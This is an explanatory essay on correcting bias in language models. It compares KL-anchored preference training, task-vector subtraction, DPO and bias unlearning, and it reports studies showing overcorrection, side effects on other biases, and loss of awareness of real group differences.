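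Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, but the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. The tuned model still suggests coffee 79% of the time. Weakening the anchor to β = 0.1 makes it suggest tea 99.8% of the time, largely ignoring the 30% who prefer coffee. A β of 0.28 would give the right split on this prompt, but other prompts would need other values. If the reference model already suggested tea 70% of the time, any finite β would move the tuned model away from the right split.

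### Trusting the base model about language only

Xiao and colleagues first replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, whose optimum matches people's preferences exactly. On the small model OPT-1.3B, this raised perplexity to over 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty, probably because most possible responses are gibberish. Although the reference model reflected people's preferences poorly, it could still distinguish language from gibberish. Their final method therefore uses the KL penalty only on responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, and the entropy bonus on the rest. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

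A developer can also state the correction directly, as a condition the model must meet, such as an even split of pronouns. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) look for the model that meets such a condition with the smallest KL divergence from the original. The developer trusts the original about everything except the condition, but correcting one attribute can still shift another.

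Suppose a model writes one-line references for nurses, using "she" in 90% of them and "he" in the rest. It calls 80% of the women and 30% of the men warm, and the others skilled.

| | Uses "she" | Warm, overall | Warm, women | Warm, men | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 75% | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| Even pronouns, smallest change | 50% | 55% | 80% | 30% | 0.51 |
| Even pronouns, overall warmth kept | 50% | 75% | 93% | 57% | 0.62 |
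| Distance rewarded on the pronoun | 0% | 30% | – | 30% | 2.30 |

The smallest change that evens out the pronouns also cuts the share of nurses called warm from 75% to 55%. It leaves the second stereotype intact, since the model still calls women warm far more often than men. If the developer keeps overall warmth at 75%, the model calls 93% of women warm, which strengthens a stereotype about women. Rewarding distance from the base model on the pronoun goes past an even split and removes women altogether.

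### What each method moves away from

Some debiasing methods move a model away from a second model that developers have made biased on purpose. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first trained a simple model that could use only a known superficial cue. They then trained the main model by multiplying its probabilities by the biased model's and scoring the combined prediction. Because the biased model already supplies whatever the cue predicts, the main model gains little from learning the cue. If the cue makes one of two answers correct 80% of the time, and the biased model gives that answer 80% probability, the main model scores best by giving both answers equal probability unless other evidence favors one. After training, the main model makes predictions without the biased model.

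This method doesn't reward distance from the base model, and it doesn't reward unlimited distance from the biased model, because the combined prediction still has to fit the correct answers. It could still overcorrect. In one artificial test, Clark and colleagues added a second cue that showed when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel the biased model's guess, and gave the first cue's answer an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would have given 33%. A version that learned how far to trust the biased model gave it 34.5%.

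In these early results, the best version raised the score on reading-comprehension questions with misleading sentences added from 42.5 to 51.8, but the score on ordinary questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9. The cue had been useful on ordinary questions, so a model that ignored it did worse.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked on the weights instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the original weights from the result, and moved the original model the opposite way:

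new weights = original − λ · (toxic − original)

Nothing rewards the edited model's distance from the original, and the developer limits that distance by choosing λ on held-out data. Subtraction cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent on the same comments eliminated toxic outputs by destroying the model, whose perplexity rose above ten billion.

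Later work found limits to this edit. *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) applied the same subtraction to stereotypes and describes toxicity as the easier problem. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B without harming other abilities, because the toxic weight change overlapped with changes from other kinds of training. Removing the overlap with seven unrelated fine-tuned models, including one trained on physics books, solved the problem.

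Preference training uses pairs of answers in which the unbiased one wins. The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), as *BiasGuard* (2025) gives it, is

−ln σ( β · ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · ln(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

where w is the winning answer, l is the losing one and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Whether this loss has a lowest point depends on the data. If the unbiased answer wins 75% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when its log-odds against the biased answer have risen by 1.1/β nats from their level under the reference. If it wins every time, a larger change always lowers the loss. DPO on one-sided pairs therefore does reward distance from the reference, though only in the odds between two answers.

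The clearest case of a distance reward is BiasUnlearn, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. It applies split training to bias. It uses negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method, to make stereotyped sentences less likely, trains on sentences that contradict the stereotypes, and penalises KL divergence from the original model on unrelated text.

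### A distance reward that did little measured harm

Liu and colleagues trained and tested their models on separate parts of StereoSet, a benchmark that provides three continuations of a sentence about a person. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped continuation than to the contradicting one, so 50 is neutral. The coherence score is the percentage in which it assigns a higher probability to at least one of those two than to the irrelevant continuation.

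On Llama3-8B, BiasUnlearn lowered the stereotype score from 67.7 to 51.7, while coherence fell by only 0.4 points from 94.1. Bias also fell on another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, where the religion score dropped from 74.3 to 52.4. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral lost less than 0.2 points on a ten-point conversation test. Liu and colleagues also added the weight change learned on each base model to its instruction-tuned version, which removed most of the bias there too. This fits the view that the bias arose in pretraining and that later fine-tuning left it in place.

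They then removed parts of the method, one at a time, in a run on GPT-2 Large:

| | Stereotype score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 92.5 |
| Full method | 53.7 | 93.0 |
| No KL penalty on unrelated text | 43.1 | 88.2 |
| No training on contradicting sentences | 47.6 | 57.7 |
| No contradicting sentences among those to forget | 44.7 | 86.8 |

Without the KL penalty, the model lost coherence and the bias reversed. Training on contradicting sentences preserved coherence even more than the penalty did. The full method also guards against reversal by swapping the sentences to forget with those to keep whenever the score for a type of bias drops below 50. DPO has no such safeguard. Its stereotype score on Llama3-8B kept falling as training continued, so a developer would have had to stop at the right moment.

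This is good evidence that a distance reward with enough counterweights doesn't have to damage a model's general abilities. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because a model can score 50 by being strongly stereotyped on half the examples and strongly reversed on the other half. The tests also didn't cover refusals or check whether the model still recognised real differences between groups.

### Biases that move

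Wider comparisons have found more damage. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two techniques subtracted a direction linked to the bias from the model's activations, one edited weights, and one used a prompt. Each run targeted one kind of bias (race, religion, gender or profession), and the researchers then tested for all four kinds, for 640 evaluations in total. They used a combined StereoSet score that falls if a model becomes less coherent or less balanced.

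The combined score improved significantly on the targeted bias in only 20.6% of runs, and it worsened significantly in 31.5% of evaluations of other biases. When the target was race, the average score fell by 1.7 points on race and by 3.2 on profession.

Some of this damage is probably a general loss of coherence, since the score often fell on the targeted bias too and smaller models lost the most coherence. Some side effects were beneficial. The religion results rest on only 78 examples. None of the four techniques rewards KL distance from the base model, so the study shows that debiasing against one bias can affect others, but not that a distance reward makes this worse.

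In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner demonstration with a superficial cue, answer length. They subtracted a penalty for length while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, because reward models tend to overrate long answers. They ran three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
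|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model became more confident and much less accurate on open questions, but its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the training had worked. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one bias pushes the optimisation towards others correlated with it. Penalising length, for instance, discourages hedging. All the runs included a KL anchor with β at 0.02, which did not prevent the shift. A measure of sycophancy showed no significant change.

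If length and hedging are normally distributed under the reference with a correlation of 0.5, then at the anchored optimum, a penalty that shortens answers by one standard deviation also reduces hedging by half a standard deviation. If the two were unrelated under the reference, the same penalty would not change hedging.

Lamparth and colleagues use this dependence on the reference to prove an impossibility theorem. They construct four cases that share a reward model, correction and test responses, and differ only in the reference policy. In the first case the correction succeeds, and in the second it succeeds but also shifts a second bias. In the third it shifts the bias without improving the answers, and in the fourth it overcorrects. No score computed on the fixed test responses can distinguish the cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The tester has to compare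 what the policy writes with and without the correction, and measure both the true quality of the responses and their other biases. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none with all of these measurements reported.

They also re-examined a published correction for length. The correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. Within individual prompts, though, the four best reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers.

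### When groups really do differ

Overcorrection is easiest to see when a question about groups has a factual answer. American law has applied the military draft to men and not to women, and it allows a synagogue to prefer Jewish candidates when hiring a director. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests for overcorrection with 16,000 questions, of which half call for different treatment of groups and half for equal treatment. Some have factual answers. Others, such as whether an occupation should try to recruit more members of an underrepresented group, depend on stated values.

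Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on these questions. Wang and colleagues then tested four published debiasing prompts on three of the larger models. The prompts nearly always made the models worse at recognising differences that mattered. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Questions about asylum were the exception, perhaps because the prompts made models less willing to deny asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also made them treat groups differently where they shouldn't have.

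*Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) found a similar trade-off in Japanese. When prompts lowered models' bias scores, accuracy on questions about Japanese culture also tended to fall, and the prompts that reduced bias most reduced accuracy most. Both studies changed only the prompts, so they don't measure the effect of training against bias. But a training objective that treats every difference between groups as an error would also teach a model to get real differences wrong.

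Models may know when group membership matters but fail to use that knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the value-based half of Wang and colleagues' questions to test ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. They asked each model to decide whether group membership should matter in a situation before answering. Models recognised relevant differences best with this procedure in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, even though a competing method included worked examples from the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Separating the two decisions did not always work. Some models took the shortcut in the first step, and supplying the right answer to that step sometimes failed to improve the second.

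### Separating the fault from the rest

KL divergence divides neatly between a biased attribute and everything else:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL on the attribute + average KL on the rest, given the attribute

In the nurse example, the smallest correction puts all 0.51 nats in the first part. Keeping overall warmth at 75% adds 0.11 nats to the second. A developer could in principle reward distance in the first part and penalise it in the second.

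If the second part stays at zero, the argument that rare harms stay rare still holds well. Raising "he" from 10% to 50% makes every reference for a man five times as likely, so a harm found in one in a million of the original outputs can reach at most five in a million. Without this restriction, a KL budget of 0.51 nats would allow the harm to reach about 5% of outputs. Even a reward purely for distance on the pronoun could make an output at most ten times as likely, because "he" began at 10%. The protection is weaker for rarer attributes. If the attribute began at one in 10,000, raising it to half of all outputs would make some harms 5,000 times as likely.

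The arguments about readable reasoning and retained abilities also survive, because the model writes as before once the attribute is fixed. Liu and colleagues' results on abilities fit this, although their method only approximates the split, since it lowers the probability of whole stereotyped sentences and applies its KL penalty to other text. The argument from reward errors is weaker, because a correction changes how often the policy gives answers that the reward model may misjudge, and Lamparth and colleagues' anchored runs still lost accuracy. The argument from character is the least secure, because debiasing studies rarely test for emergent misalignment.

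A developer might prefer to correct the bias once and then anchor all later training to the corrected model. This makes sense for a KL anchor, but closeness in weights is a poor substitute. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned debiased text classifiers on new tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, penalising changes to the weights raised bias in two of three tests and did not lower it in the third.

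To separate a bias from the rest of the base model's behaviour, a developer needs a reliable way to recognise the attribute in an output and a target for how common it should be. For example, the target might be to call a nurse "she" half the time, or in proportion to the actual share of women in the profession. The developer also has to know where a difference between groups is real or wanted, and which correlated traits should change along with the attribute. A developer who knows all this can train towards the target directly, without rewarding distance from the base model. Even with a carefully chosen target, biases that nobody thought to measure can still grow.
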